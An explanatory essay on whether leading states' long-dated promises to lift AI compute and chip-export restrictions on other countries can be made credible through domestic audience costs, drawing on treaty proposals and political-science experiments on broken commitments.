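# Audience costs and long-dated promises to lift AI restrictions on foreign states

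## The promise to lift AI restrictions on a future date

An AI sunset is a promise to end a restriction on advanced AI on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The idea is part of a wider debate over whether governments should slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. If the few states that lead in AI decide that the technology is too dangerous to spread freely, they will need other states to accept limits too, and those states will want to know how long the limits last. The restricting states are the leaders, which keep the restrictions in force and promise to lift them. The waiting states are those that accept the limits now and stand to gain when they end. The due date is the day on which the restricting states have promised to lift the restrictions.

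A promise of this kind may not be due until many years after a leader makes it, and no court can force a great power to honour it. One proposed reason to believe it anyway is audience costs, a concept from the study of international bargaining. Audience costs are the domestic support a leader loses for making a public commitment to another state and then breaking it. A leader who expects to lose support for breaking a commitment has a reason to keep it, and foreign governments that can see this have a reason to trust it.

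### What governments could restrict, and for whom

The most common target is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most set a compute threshold and regulate whatever exceeds it. The thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Compute appeals to treaty drafters because it depends on physical chips, which inspectors can find and count.

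Chips are also a target in their own right. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that argues for an international halt to superintelligence, describes a supply chain controlled by a few companies. American companies, above all NVIDIA, design most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and three Korean and American companies dominate the memory market. A coalition of these companies' governments could cut a country off from the supply, and the harm would grow each year as the country's existing chips wore out and became obsolete.

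Governments could restrict the use of finished models too. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) noted that in January 2025 the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not offer them in China, Russia or Iran. A law could require companies to withhold the strongest systems from many more countries.

The United States would almost certainly be a restricting state. China could be either a restricting state or a waiting one. American chip controls restrict it today, but under a treaty with the United States it would help restrict everyone else. Most other countries would be waiting states, from those with a modest AI industry to those with almost none.

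Waiting states have good reasons to ask for an end date. Each year under the limits may slow their growth and deepen their dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could use their control of AI resources to extract political concessions, as states that control oil do now, and that countries without advanced AI may struggle to regulate the foreign systems used within their borders. To states outside the leading group, a restriction with no end date looks much like a permanent ranking of nations. Anyone can also check whether a date has passed, whereas someone has to judge whether AI has become "safe enough".

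### What researchers have proposed

The proposal closest to a dated sunset is in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps training compute and ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A party may also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

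The cap may last longer than five years. If the parties agree on conditions for lifting it, it presumably stays until somebody finds that those conditions hold. The withdrawal clause does not help much either, because a state that left when the cap was not lifted would still have to buy its chips from somebody. The clause is meant to protect the leading signatories' position. Finke arrives at four months by imagining an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to match the leading signatories, and asking how much warning they would need to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

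Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set no date for lifting restrictions. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until development can go ahead safely. They think this may take decades and doubt that a five-year pause would be enough. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

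Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and on the equipment for making them. A sister text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would let them own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision, and would apply a presumption of denial to any request to sell them AI chips.

Scher and colleagues list conditions that might justify lifting the halt, including several years of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. They leave the details open to debate. Their draft agreement has unlimited duration, and amendments take effect by consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Other parties may recommend changes, but the Council need not adopt them. A waiting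 state that thought the halt should end would therefore have no vote on lifting it unless the Council had admitted that state as a member. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that access to the benefits of AI could serve as an inducement for states to join international safety agreements. They model this "Grand Bargain" on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the weapons risk. The leading states might share the inputs to AI (computing power, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, or some of the money. The proposal has no timetable. It becomes an AI sunset only if part of the reward is the later end of a restriction, for example a licence to import advanced chips after five years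 of compliance.

No agreement in force in December 2026 contains an AI sunset. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and Finke describes efforts towards any such agreement as at a very early stage. In September 2026, however, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements that ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their summit produced no binding agreement on AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

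Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They also agreed to establish what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither agreement sets a date for lifting any restrictions. Shortly before the meeting, Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance.

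Older treaties offer only partial models. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change and found none that states criteria for ending the whole treaty. Fixed terms have more precedent. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension, similar to Finke's five years plus two.

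### Waiting states pay first

The problem with an AI sunset is that the waiting states must fulfil their side of the bargain first. They cap their training runs, open their data centres to inspectors and perhaps give up on a chip industry of their own, and they cannot get those years back. The restricting states act only at the end, when they raise the cap or issue the export licences. By the due date they already have what they bargained for, and delay may suit them because it preserves their lead, maintains their leverage over other governments and spares them the worry of an accident abroad. The waiting states have meanwhile lost much of their bargaining power, because a country that never got the hardware cannot credibly threaten to rejoin the race.

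The problem is worse for restrictions that apply only to foreigners. A compute cap of Finke's kind also binds American and Chinese companies, which have a large economic stake in ending it and would press their own governments to relax it. When a government denies chips or models only to foreigners, the firms that sell them lose customers and so have some reason to want the restriction lifted, but the state keeps its advantage while the restriction lasts.

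The credibility of the promise also depends on whether the restriction ends by default. A treaty cap with an expiry date lapses unless those who want more time win agreement to extend it. An export control in national law stays in force until a government repeals it, unless the law has its own expiry date. A promise to lift an AI restriction is therefore least credible when the restriction applies only to the waiting states and someone must act to end it.

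Researchers on AI governance have noticed the problem, though mostly in passing, and Finke remarks that how such agreements should end has had little attention. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, states the problem most plainly, listing "the continued enforcement of initial AI benefit-sharing promises" among the hurdles to treaties on advanced AI. On its account, such promises weaken over time because states behind in AI will fear that the leaders can easily walk them back as the gap in capability grows. The article argues that a steep enough gap in AI becomes a gap in economic, political and military power.

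As a remedy, the article also proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. This could make a promise to share benefits nearly irrevocable. The idea is ingenious, but it constrains only the acts a state has delegated to AI agents. It would not stop a president from breaking a promise to lift an export ban by leaving the ban in place.

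Dennis and colleagues describe the same danger from the recipient's side. A leading state could renege, and a country that had planned around the promised benefits might end up more vulnerable and dependent than before. They expect recipients to be sceptical, and they cite foreign aid as a precedent. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that figure in 2023. A general spending target is a looser commitment than a treaty promise to a named state, but the example still shows how easily governments fail to keep commitments to foreigners.

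The same work gives an example from a private company that is closer in form. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with any excess to go to a non-profit body. That promise was easy to make while the profits were remote, but by early 2025 OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract more investment.

### What an AI sunset demands of audience costs

Audience costs look attractive here because voters at home would punish a leader for a breach that nobody abroad can punish in court. But they are weaker for an AI sunset, for four reasons. The date is years away, quite possibly after the leader who made the promise has left office. Few voters are likely to notice when it passes, since nothing visible happens when a government fails to lift a rule. The people who gain from the lifting are largely foreigners, who have no vote in the restricting state. And voters who fear AI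 may be glad that the restriction stays.

Suppose that these strains turn out to be fatal. It still would not follow that the restricting states will break their promise. On the due date the sitting leader compares what delay brings with what it costs. Write *B* for the leader's benefit from keeping the restriction in place, *A* for the audience costs of the breach, and *R* for every other cost, such as lost chip sales, retaliation or damage to the state's name abroad. The leader delays if

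*B* > *A* + *R*.

If *A* is zero, the leader still lifts the restriction on time whenever *R* is greater than *B*. Even if *A* is large, the leader may break the promise because *B* is larger. A forecast that the restricting states will break the promise therefore depends on all three quantities, while the claim that audience costs fail concerns only *A*.

The distinction matters most on the day of signing, when waiting states must decide and can only guess what *B* and *R* will be when the promised date arrives. If *A* is close to zero, they need another reason to trust the promise. Without one, they may refuse to sign even if the restricting states would have kept their word.

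## How voters are supposed to hold leaders to promises made abroad

Political scientists developed the idea of audience costs to explain why one government would believe another's threat of war. Most of the evidence still concerns such threats, so its relevance to a state waiting for AI restrictions to be lifted depends on which parts of the argument also apply to promises of cooperation.

### Threats in a crisis

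Suppose two governments dispute a piece of territory. Each can count the other's tanks, but neither knows how much the other would endure for the land, and each gains by seeming more willing to fight than it is. A private threat is weak evidence of that willingness, because a government that would never fight can make the same threat.

Fearon (1994) proposed in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that leaders can make threats believable by issuing them in front of their own voters. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down gives up the disputed territory, a loss that stays the same however long the crisis lasts. If the leader has made a public threat, he or she also incurs audience costs, which grow as the confrontation goes on.

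Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt the theory but explain clearly how it is supposed to work. A public threat is riskier for a leader who would not fight than for one who would, so bluffers make fewer threats and an opponent has more reason to believe the ones it hears. Threats can also change what a leader wants to do. Once retreating would do enough political damage at home, the leader may prefer to fight over land that was not worth a war at the outset. An opponent who sees this will give way, but if both leaders commit themselves before either learns that the other has done so, the result can be war.

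Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, reduces the logic to three moves. Leader A demands a prize worth 1. Leader B concedes or resists. If B resists, A either fights or backs down. Suppose, for illustration, that war is worth −0.3 to A. If voters would not punish A for backing down, retreat is worth 0, so A would back down, and B, expecting this, resists. Now suppose that voters would punish a retreat so heavily that it is worth −0.5. A would rather fight, so resisting now means war, and B concedes unless B prefers war to giving up the prize. If B concedes, A gets the prize without a war because A's voters would have punished a retreat.

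Fearon concluded from the full model that once a crisis has begun, observable military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down, because both leaders took them into account before it started. The outcome depends instead on which leader would face the higher audience costs. Fearon expected this to be the leader of a democracy, but Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that this was a working hypothesis, not part of the model. Slantchev also stresses that Fearon assumed voters would punish a leader for backing down and did not explain why. Later theorists have found it surprisingly hard to show why self-interested voters would do so.

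### From threats to promises

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, extended the claim to leaders who fail to follow through on a "threat or commitment", and contrasted two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they face only if they fail to follow through. If audience costs work for treaties, they work by tying hands, because a leader loses little by signing a treaty and is penalised only for breaking it.

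Other scholars then applied the argument to trade, investment and international agreements in general. In Bearce and Cook's (2015) summary of this broader version, citizens can see when their government breaks an international commitment, and they punish it. The broader version has had much less scrutiny than the original. Snyder and Borghard note that work on audience costs generally treats threats differently from promises, and that it concentrates on threats made during a crisis rather than commitments made well in advance. An AI sunset is a promise that leaders would make years in advance.

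Some of Fearon's conditions do not fit promises to lift AI restrictions well. In his model, audience costs rise because the crisis escalates, and every speech or troop movement makes a later retreat more embarrassing. There is no such escalation while foreign states wait for the restrictions to end, so the public's stake in the promise is more likely to shrink than to grow unless leaders keep repeating it. Retreating in a crisis also makes a leader look weak in front of an enemy, whereas continuing to restrict foreign AI makes a leader look tough, if anything. These promises are an easier case in one respect, because audience costs only have to outweigh the advantages of delay, rather than make a leader prefer war.

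For voters to secure an AI sunset, six things must happen:

1. The leader makes the commitment in public.
2. Voters learn that the government has broken it.
3. They blame the leader who is in office on the due date. The degree to which they hold that leader responsible for the commitment and its breach is the leader's culpability.
4. They disapprove of the breach.
5. Their disapproval costs the leader something, such as re-election or support for other policies.
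6. The waiting states foresee all of this when they decide whether to sign.

The first five are enough to bind the leader, whatever foreigners think. The sixth matters to the waiting states. Without it, they could reject a sound promise or, worse, give up years of AI development for an empty one.

### How voters react to a broken commitment

History is a poor guide to how harshly voters punish leaders, because leaders who expect severe punishment avoid provoking it. Researchers are therefore least likely to observe the cases in which audience costs would be highest. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by asking survey respondents about an invented crisis.

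The participants were a nationally representative random sample of 1,127 American adults, surveyed in 2004. They all read about a country that sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the background (the invader's strength, motives and type of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the economy) so that the result would not depend on any single detail. Half read that the president stayed out of the conflict, and the other half read that the president made a threat and did not carry it out. In every version, the invader ended up in control of its neighbour.

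Among respondents who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that the president stayed out. Tomz measures the audience cost as this gap of 16 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 22. The neighbour fell in both versions, so distress at its fate cannot explain the difference. In other experiments, Tomz found that the audience cost rises with the level of military escalation, as Fearon had assumed.

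Tomz concluded that people minded partly because they thought backing down would hurt the country's reputation. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, gives more detail on the reasons Tomz collected. Some 72% of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Most were concerned about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

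This matters for an AI sunset because breaking a promise to lift restrictions damages a state's reputation for reliability rather than its reputation for resolve. A reputation for reliability is other states' belief, based on past conduct, that the state keeps its agreements. A voter could think that a president who keeps an export ban past its promised end has damaged that reputation but shown plenty of resolve. Some of Tomz's 16 points may therefore not apply to an AI sunset.

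Levy and colleagues came closer to isolating inconsistency. They reasoned that if voters dislike a gap between words and deeds, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. They called this "backing in", in contrast to "backing out" of a threat. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the country as a whole. The crisis was almost the same as Tomz's, but the president could keep or break either commitment. The results below exclude two groups who also heard an excuse.

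| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out (backed out) | 29% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops (backed in) | 41% |

Approval was 22 points lower for a president who threatened force and then stayed out (backing out) than for one who promised to stay out and did. It was 12 points lower for a president who promised to stay out and then used force (backing in) than for one who threatened force and used it. The final policy is the same within each comparison, so the difference is the consistency effect, the change in a leader's approval caused by learning that a policy breaks an earlier commitment.

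It is unclear which of the two figures better suits an AI sunset. In form, breaking the promise resembles backing out, since the leader announces an action and then does not take it. Levy and colleagues suggest that voters may punish backing out more partly because the threat in their story had an explicit trigger, which made the inconsistency easy to see, whereas respondents may have taken the promise to stay out to mean "at this time". A calendar date is about as explicit as a trigger can be. But a president who keeps a restriction in place can hardly look weak, and neither can one who backs in, since backing in means using force. The 12-point figure is probably the better guide to how much voters punish inconsistency alone.

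Even that figure comes from a promise unlike an AI sunset, because the president in the story offered no foreign state a reward for good behaviour. Levy and colleagues also observe that the promise addressed Americans at least as much as anyone abroad. In their follow-up questions, worry that other countries would not believe future American threats and promises did much to explain disapproval of both backing in and backing out, while doubts about the president's competence explained less. This is more encouraging, because that worry is much closer to what a waiting state would want American voters to feel.

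### Whether foreigners expect the punishment

Audience costs reassure a foreign government only if it expects them, and Snyder and Borghard doubt that it will. Psychologists have found that people tend to see a rival as more united than it is and to attribute its conduct to its character rather than to pressures on it. A government that thinks this way would pay little attention to a foreign president's approval rating.

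Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether Americans expect a foreign leader to lose approval at home after threatening the United States and backing down. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 people a story about a dispute between the United States and "Country A" over an American military base in a neighbouring country. In some versions, the leader of Country A threatened to remove the base by force, then did nothing when the United States refused to leave. In others, the leader made no threat. Participants then estimated whether the people of Country A would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

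The share who expected approval was 28.6 points lower after an empty threat. Describing Country A as a democracy rather than a dictatorship made no significant difference. A threat also added more than 20 points to the share who thought an attack likely. But as Takei and colleagues acknowledge of earlier studies, a public threat may be credible for reasons other than audience costs, such as fear for the country's reputation abroad.

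Politicians seem to expect audience costs too. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave a similar story to 47 members of the British House of Commons. Of those who read that a prime minister had made an empty threat, 59% thought a majority of British voters would disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. However, these MPs were predicting how their own voters would react, not how voters in another country would.

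People expect voters to punish an empty threat when a researcher gives them the facts. Takei and colleagues' participants did not have to work out whether anybody in Country A was paying attention, or whether its leader would still be in office. The participants were members of the general public, not diplomats. The researchers defend this choice partly because an earlier study of resolve found broadly similar results among Americans and members of the Israeli parliament. But a waiting state's officials have a harder task than either group, because on the day of signing they have to predict how another country's voters will react to a breach that may be many years away.

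### When disapproval is enough to bind a leader

A leader tempted to break a promise compares the approval they would have after breaking it with the approval they would have after keeping it. Trager and Vavreck (2011) made this point about threats in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. They compared backing down with all the president's other options, including war, and found that the penalty for backing down can grow so large that a president would prefer to fight a war the country will not win.

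Levy and colleagues found that a president who had threatened force could expect 53% approval for sending troops and 29% for staying out, a difference of 24 points. The consistency effect accounts for 22 of those points. The other two come from the policy effect, the change in approval caused by liking or disliking the policy itself, whatever was promised. The policy effect was tiny because respondents hardly cared whether the president intervened. Consistent presidents got 53% approval for fighting and 51% for staying out, a difference well within the margin of error.

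There is no reason to expect such a balance over AI. The leader's calculation on the due date therefore needs a term for each effect, and it needs to allow for voters who never hear of the breach or who blame somebody else. Voters bind the leader only if

*n* × *a* × *c* > *p* + *g*.

Here *n* is the share of voters who learn of the breach, and *a*, which measures culpability, is the share of those voters who blame the sitting leader. The consistency effect, *c*, is the average loss of approval among voters who learn of the breach and blame the leader. The policy effect, *p*, is the approval the leader gains by keeping the restriction, and *g* is the leader's other gains from keeping it, in the same units.

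The left-hand side is *A* from earlier, the audience costs of the breach. The right-hand side is *B* − *R*, the benefit of keeping the restriction minus every other cost of doing so. *g* is therefore net of lost chip sales and foreign retaliation, and it can be negative.

It is odd to measure a technological lead in points of approval, but one way to do it is to ask how many points the leader would give up to have it. A president in a close race for re-election might give up very few, while one who cannot run again might give up a great many, which would make *g* large. The inequality thus allows for the possibility that disapproval matters little to the leader.

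The standard experiments measure only *c*. Everyone given Tomz's empty-threat story learned of the breach from it, so *n* was 1. The same president made the threat and failed to carry it out, and the story offered nobody else to blame, so *a* was also 1. (If some respondents did not hold the president responsible, their indifference is already averaged into the 16 points.) Levy and colleagues' experiment has the same two features. This design is sensible for testing whether people dislike broken commitments, but it also means the published figures are close to a ceiling, because *n* and *a* are shares and can only lower the total.

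Consider the case most favourable to audience costs. A president announces on television in March that a restriction on chip exports will end in December, and then lets the date pass. Suppose that the whole country hears of it and holds the president responsible. With Tomz's figure for *c*,

1 × 1 × 16 = 16,

so voters bind the president as long as *p* + *g* is below 16 points. Say that keeping the restriction would please enough voters to gain 5 points, and that the president values the other advantages at 4. The total is 9, and the president lifts the restriction on time. If the restriction were popular enough to gain 12 points and the other advantages were worth 6, the total would be 18 and the president would break the promise, despite paying the full audience cost.

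The result holds under somewhat looser assumptions. If 80% of voters hear of the breach and 90% of those blame the president, the audience cost is 0.8 × 0.9 × 16, or about 11.5 points, which still exceeds 9. If *c* is instead 12 points, the experimental figure for backing in, the audience cost falls to about 8.6 and the president keeps the restriction. Apart from the two experimental figures for *c*, these numbers are invented, but they suggest that voters could hold a leader to a promise over a few months when the temptation to break it is moderate. The size of *p* is the obvious weak point. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) used an experiment on international agreements to test whether audiences care more about promises or policies.

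### Objections from history

If audience costs are as large as the experiments suggest, there should be signs of them in real crises. Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any signs, though they deliberately looked for cases that should have suited the theory, such as those with clear ultimatums and shows of force. The clearest case was the Suez crisis of 1956. On their reading, the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish it for the empty threat.

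They think one reason is that leaders seldom say anything definite enough to be held to. They cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that committed a government to anything new. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". An AI sunset could avoid this problem, since the waiting states have every reason to insist on a date. But the restricting states have just as much reason to offer a loosely worded relaxation condition instead, meaning a test that must be met before the restriction ends.

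Snyder and Borghard's more damaging objection is that voters care far more about the substance of a policy than about consistency. The best evidence for audience costs would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and then backing down. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear-cut case. Where the public did punish a leader for an empty threat, it had usually been hawkish from the start, so it is hard to tell whether people were angry about the inconsistency or simply wanted the war.

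Where voters fear AI, a leader's promise to lift AI restrictions on a foreign state at a later date depends on those voters punishing the leader for breaking it, even though they want the restrictions kept.

Experiments are the natural reply, because they can separate factors that occur together in history. Snyder and Borghard acknowledge that Tomz found substantial audience costs even after accounting for respondents' views on policy. But they object that a survey draws respondents' attention to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. This objection challenges setting *n* at 1 in the inequality, but does not challenge *c*.

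They also argue that the public cares about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat, so a leader who ignores an insult may lose as much support as one who makes a threat and then does nothing. Concern for honour could explain part of the penalty for backing out of a threat, but it does not easily explain why a president who went to war after promising not to should lose 12 points.

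The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), after studying great-power crises, several of them from before the First World War. As Slantchev summarises the argument, democratic leaders avoid commitments that would tie their hands, opponents ignore the ones they do make, and other factors better explain how crises end.

Slantchev concedes the last point for many crises but thinks the other two conflict, because leaders would not take such trouble to avoid public commitments that did not bind them, and opponents would not ignore commitments that did. This is a good debating point, but both claims can be true if audience costs are small. A leader may avoid a minor embarrassment even if it is too small for a foreign government to rely on.

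Slantchev's better evidence comes from Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it settled for less than it had led people to expect. Trachtenberg also describes how Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, could no longer make even small concessions to France once their dispute over Fashoda, on the Nile, became public in 1898. Snyder and Borghard interpret Fashoda differently. The British public and much of the cabinet already wanted a hard line before Salisbury published the diplomatic correspondence, so on their account he was following opinion and the publication changed little.

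Gartzke and Lupu (2012) explain in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* why disagreements like this are hard to settle from archives. A leader who planned to use public anger as a bargaining tool would be unwise to write the plan down, so a lack of documents proves little. And if audience costs work well, opponents give way early, leaving no retreat to study. On the second point, Snyder and Borghard fairly respond that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can study what happened to those leaders.

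Researchers can also infer audience costs from how states behave. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) fits a model of crisis escalation to real disputes and estimates audience costs for each country. In the model, governments also consider what happens after the present dispute, and may accept a large audience cost today if they expect it to bring lasting peace. By the same logic, a leader might accept a few weeks of bad headlines for breaking a promise to lift AI restrictions in exchange for a longer technological lead.

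Gartzke and Lupu defend audience cost theory by faulting its critics' methods, but they are not convinced by the theory themselves. They think its weakest assumption is that the public knows enough to punish leaders. Most people know little about foreign policy, and the news media may not tell them when a leader has broken a commitment. Gartzke and Lupu raise this doubt even about military crises, which tend to fill the news. A missed date for lifting an export rule would probably get less coverage.

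## When the leader who made the promise has left office

In the experiments of Tomz and of Levy and colleagues, the same president makes and breaks the commitment. With an AI sunset, one leader may make the promise and another may break it. If voters think the second leader isn't bound by the first one's promise, they will blame that leader less for breaking it, which lowers the audience costs.

### Who will be in office on the due date

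Americans elect a president every four years, so a five-year sunset always spans an election. A president who serves two full terms will still be in office on the due date only after signing in the first three of those eight years. Even then the due date falls in the second term, when the president has no re-election to lose. (A vice-president who takes over part-way through somebody else's term can be an exception.)

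The Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. A vice-president who serves two years or less of another president's term can still be elected twice, so the longest possible unbroken presidency is ten years. A promise to lift restrictions more than ten years later will therefore fall due after the president who made it has left office, unless that president has returned, as Donald Trump did. If Trump had promised in February 2017 to lift a restriction in eleven years, the promise would fall due in February 2028, during his second term.

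If an agreement is signed in December 2026, any promise due more than 26 months after signing would fall to a later president, because Trump's second term ends on 20 January 2029. Finke's five-year cap on training compute, for example, would end in December 2031, under the winner of the 2028 election.

A US president's successor will quite likely belong to the other party. Of the 14 changes of president between January 1953 and January 2025, 11 brought in the other party. Of the three exceptions, one followed an assassination, one followed a resignation, and one was George H. W. Bush's election in 1988.

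In China, by contrast, Xi Jinping could sign a ten-year agreement in December 2026 and still be in charge when it fell due, at the age of 83. The legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and the more powerful post of Communist Party leader already had no formal limit. Xi would clearly be responsible for a breach, but Chinese citizens could not vote him out for it, so any punishment would have to come from inside the party.

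### Whether voters blame a successor

The best evidence on inherited responsibility comes from war. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls leaders culpable if they were in office when a war began, or if they took over during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. The data set covers 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders (Croco, *Understanding Leader Behavior*). Domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost, but spared those who lost after taking over without such a connection. Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, describes this difference in the likelihood of punishment as significant. Culpable leaders were also more likely to achieve a favourable outcome, as one would expect if they had more to fear from defeat.

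If this also holds for promises to lift AI restrictions, a successor from the signer's party would inherit the blame for a broken promise, and a successor from the rival party would largely escape it. But a leader who inherits a losing war may have no good way out, while a president who inherits a promise to lift chip controls can usually keep it by ordering officials to change a rule. Breaking the promise is therefore the successor's own decision.

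How much voters blame a new president for breaking a predecessor's promise depends on why they object. Tomz's respondents usually complained that the president had said one thing and done another. That complaint cannot apply to a successor who never made the promise, especially one who campaigned against it. But the worry that other countries will stop believing American promises could persist under a new president, because it concerns the country's credibility no matter who made the promise.

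Croco thinks that blame is easier to assign than scholars usually assume, especially in matters of security. This is plausible for wars, which people tend to associate with the leader who started them, but less so for an export rule that one president introduced, a second gave an end date, and a third kept in force past that date.

An experiment could settle much of this by telling some respondents that a president broke his or her own promise, and others that the president broke a promise made by a predecessor from the same party or the other one. Published experiments of this design are hard to find. The nearest match is a survey experiment from early January 2025, just before Trump's second inauguration, which its researchers describe in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*. Some American respondents read expert projections that the United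 States would probably leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, which it had joined under Barack Obama and rejoined under Joe Biden. Others read that it would probably stay.

In the experiment, news of a likely withdrawal weakened support for the agreement, especially among the withdrawing leader's supporters. Audience costs require the opposite reaction. Voters who care whether their country keeps its word should stand by an agreement when a president threatens to leave it, or at least resent the president for leaving. But the experiment measured support for the agreement, and a voter can support a treaty less while still thinking it wrong to break it.

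Leaders may be able to persuade voters in the same way on security commitments. Bäcker-Peral and Park's *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) reports a survey experiment on American voters that focused mainly on the alliance with South Korea. It concludes that leaders may be able to lower the domestic audience costs of reneging on an ally. A president from the other party could easily argue that a weak predecessor gave away America's lead by agreeing to an AI sunset.

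Parties outlast presidents. If voters punish the party for broken promises, a president who plans to hand over to a party colleague has a reason to keep a predecessor's promises and to make only promises the party can accept. Foreign governments seem to notice which party a leader belongs to. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* reports that Amanda Licht, Cathy Xuanxuan Wu and Scott Wolford studied disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007 and found that escalation was more likely when a democracy's new leader came from a different party than the previous one. Rivals may expect a new leader from the same party to make similar decisions, so they have less reason to test that leader.

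The reply works well for a handover within one party, but handovers in the United States are more often between parties. When the other party takes over, party loyalty may even work against the promise, because that party's voters never liked the president who made it. That leaves voters' concern for the country's word, which is real, but nobody has measured how many points of approval a president would lose because of it for breaking a predecessor's promise.

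The same study found, however, that among autocracies, disputes were more likely to escalate under new leaders closely tied to the previous regime. Licht argues that these heirs, unlike democratic ones, don't have to serve the same constituencies and can do as they please. In China, if Xi left office before the due date, a successor from the same party would offer less continuity than the shared party name suggests.

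### When foreign punishment ends with the leader

Voters may have a reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise even when the breach suited them. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith (2000) found that this reason comes from how foreign governments retaliate. Governments often announce that their quarrel is with a leader, not the people. If they mean it, their punishment lasts only while that leader holds office, and voters can restore good relations by choosing somebody else.

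After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because it had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to the new regime of his son Abdullah, although Abdullah had changed few if any policies.

McGillivray and Smith model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. In their numerical example, a state gets 4 if it alone cheats, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both cheat and 1 if only the other state cheats. If the other state responds to cheating by ending cooperation for good, the state that cheated gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation then survives only if δ, the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the current one, is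 at least 1/2.

Now let foreigners refuse to cooperate only with the individual who cheated. Voters remove the cheat, cooperation resumes, and the ex-leader loses the value of holding office, *w*, in every later round. The leader stays honest if

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + *w*).

If office is worth 10, δ need only be 1/11, or about 0.09. Even a very impatient leader then keeps agreements, including ones that voters would like to see broken, because voters would accept the gains from cheating but then remove the leader responsible.

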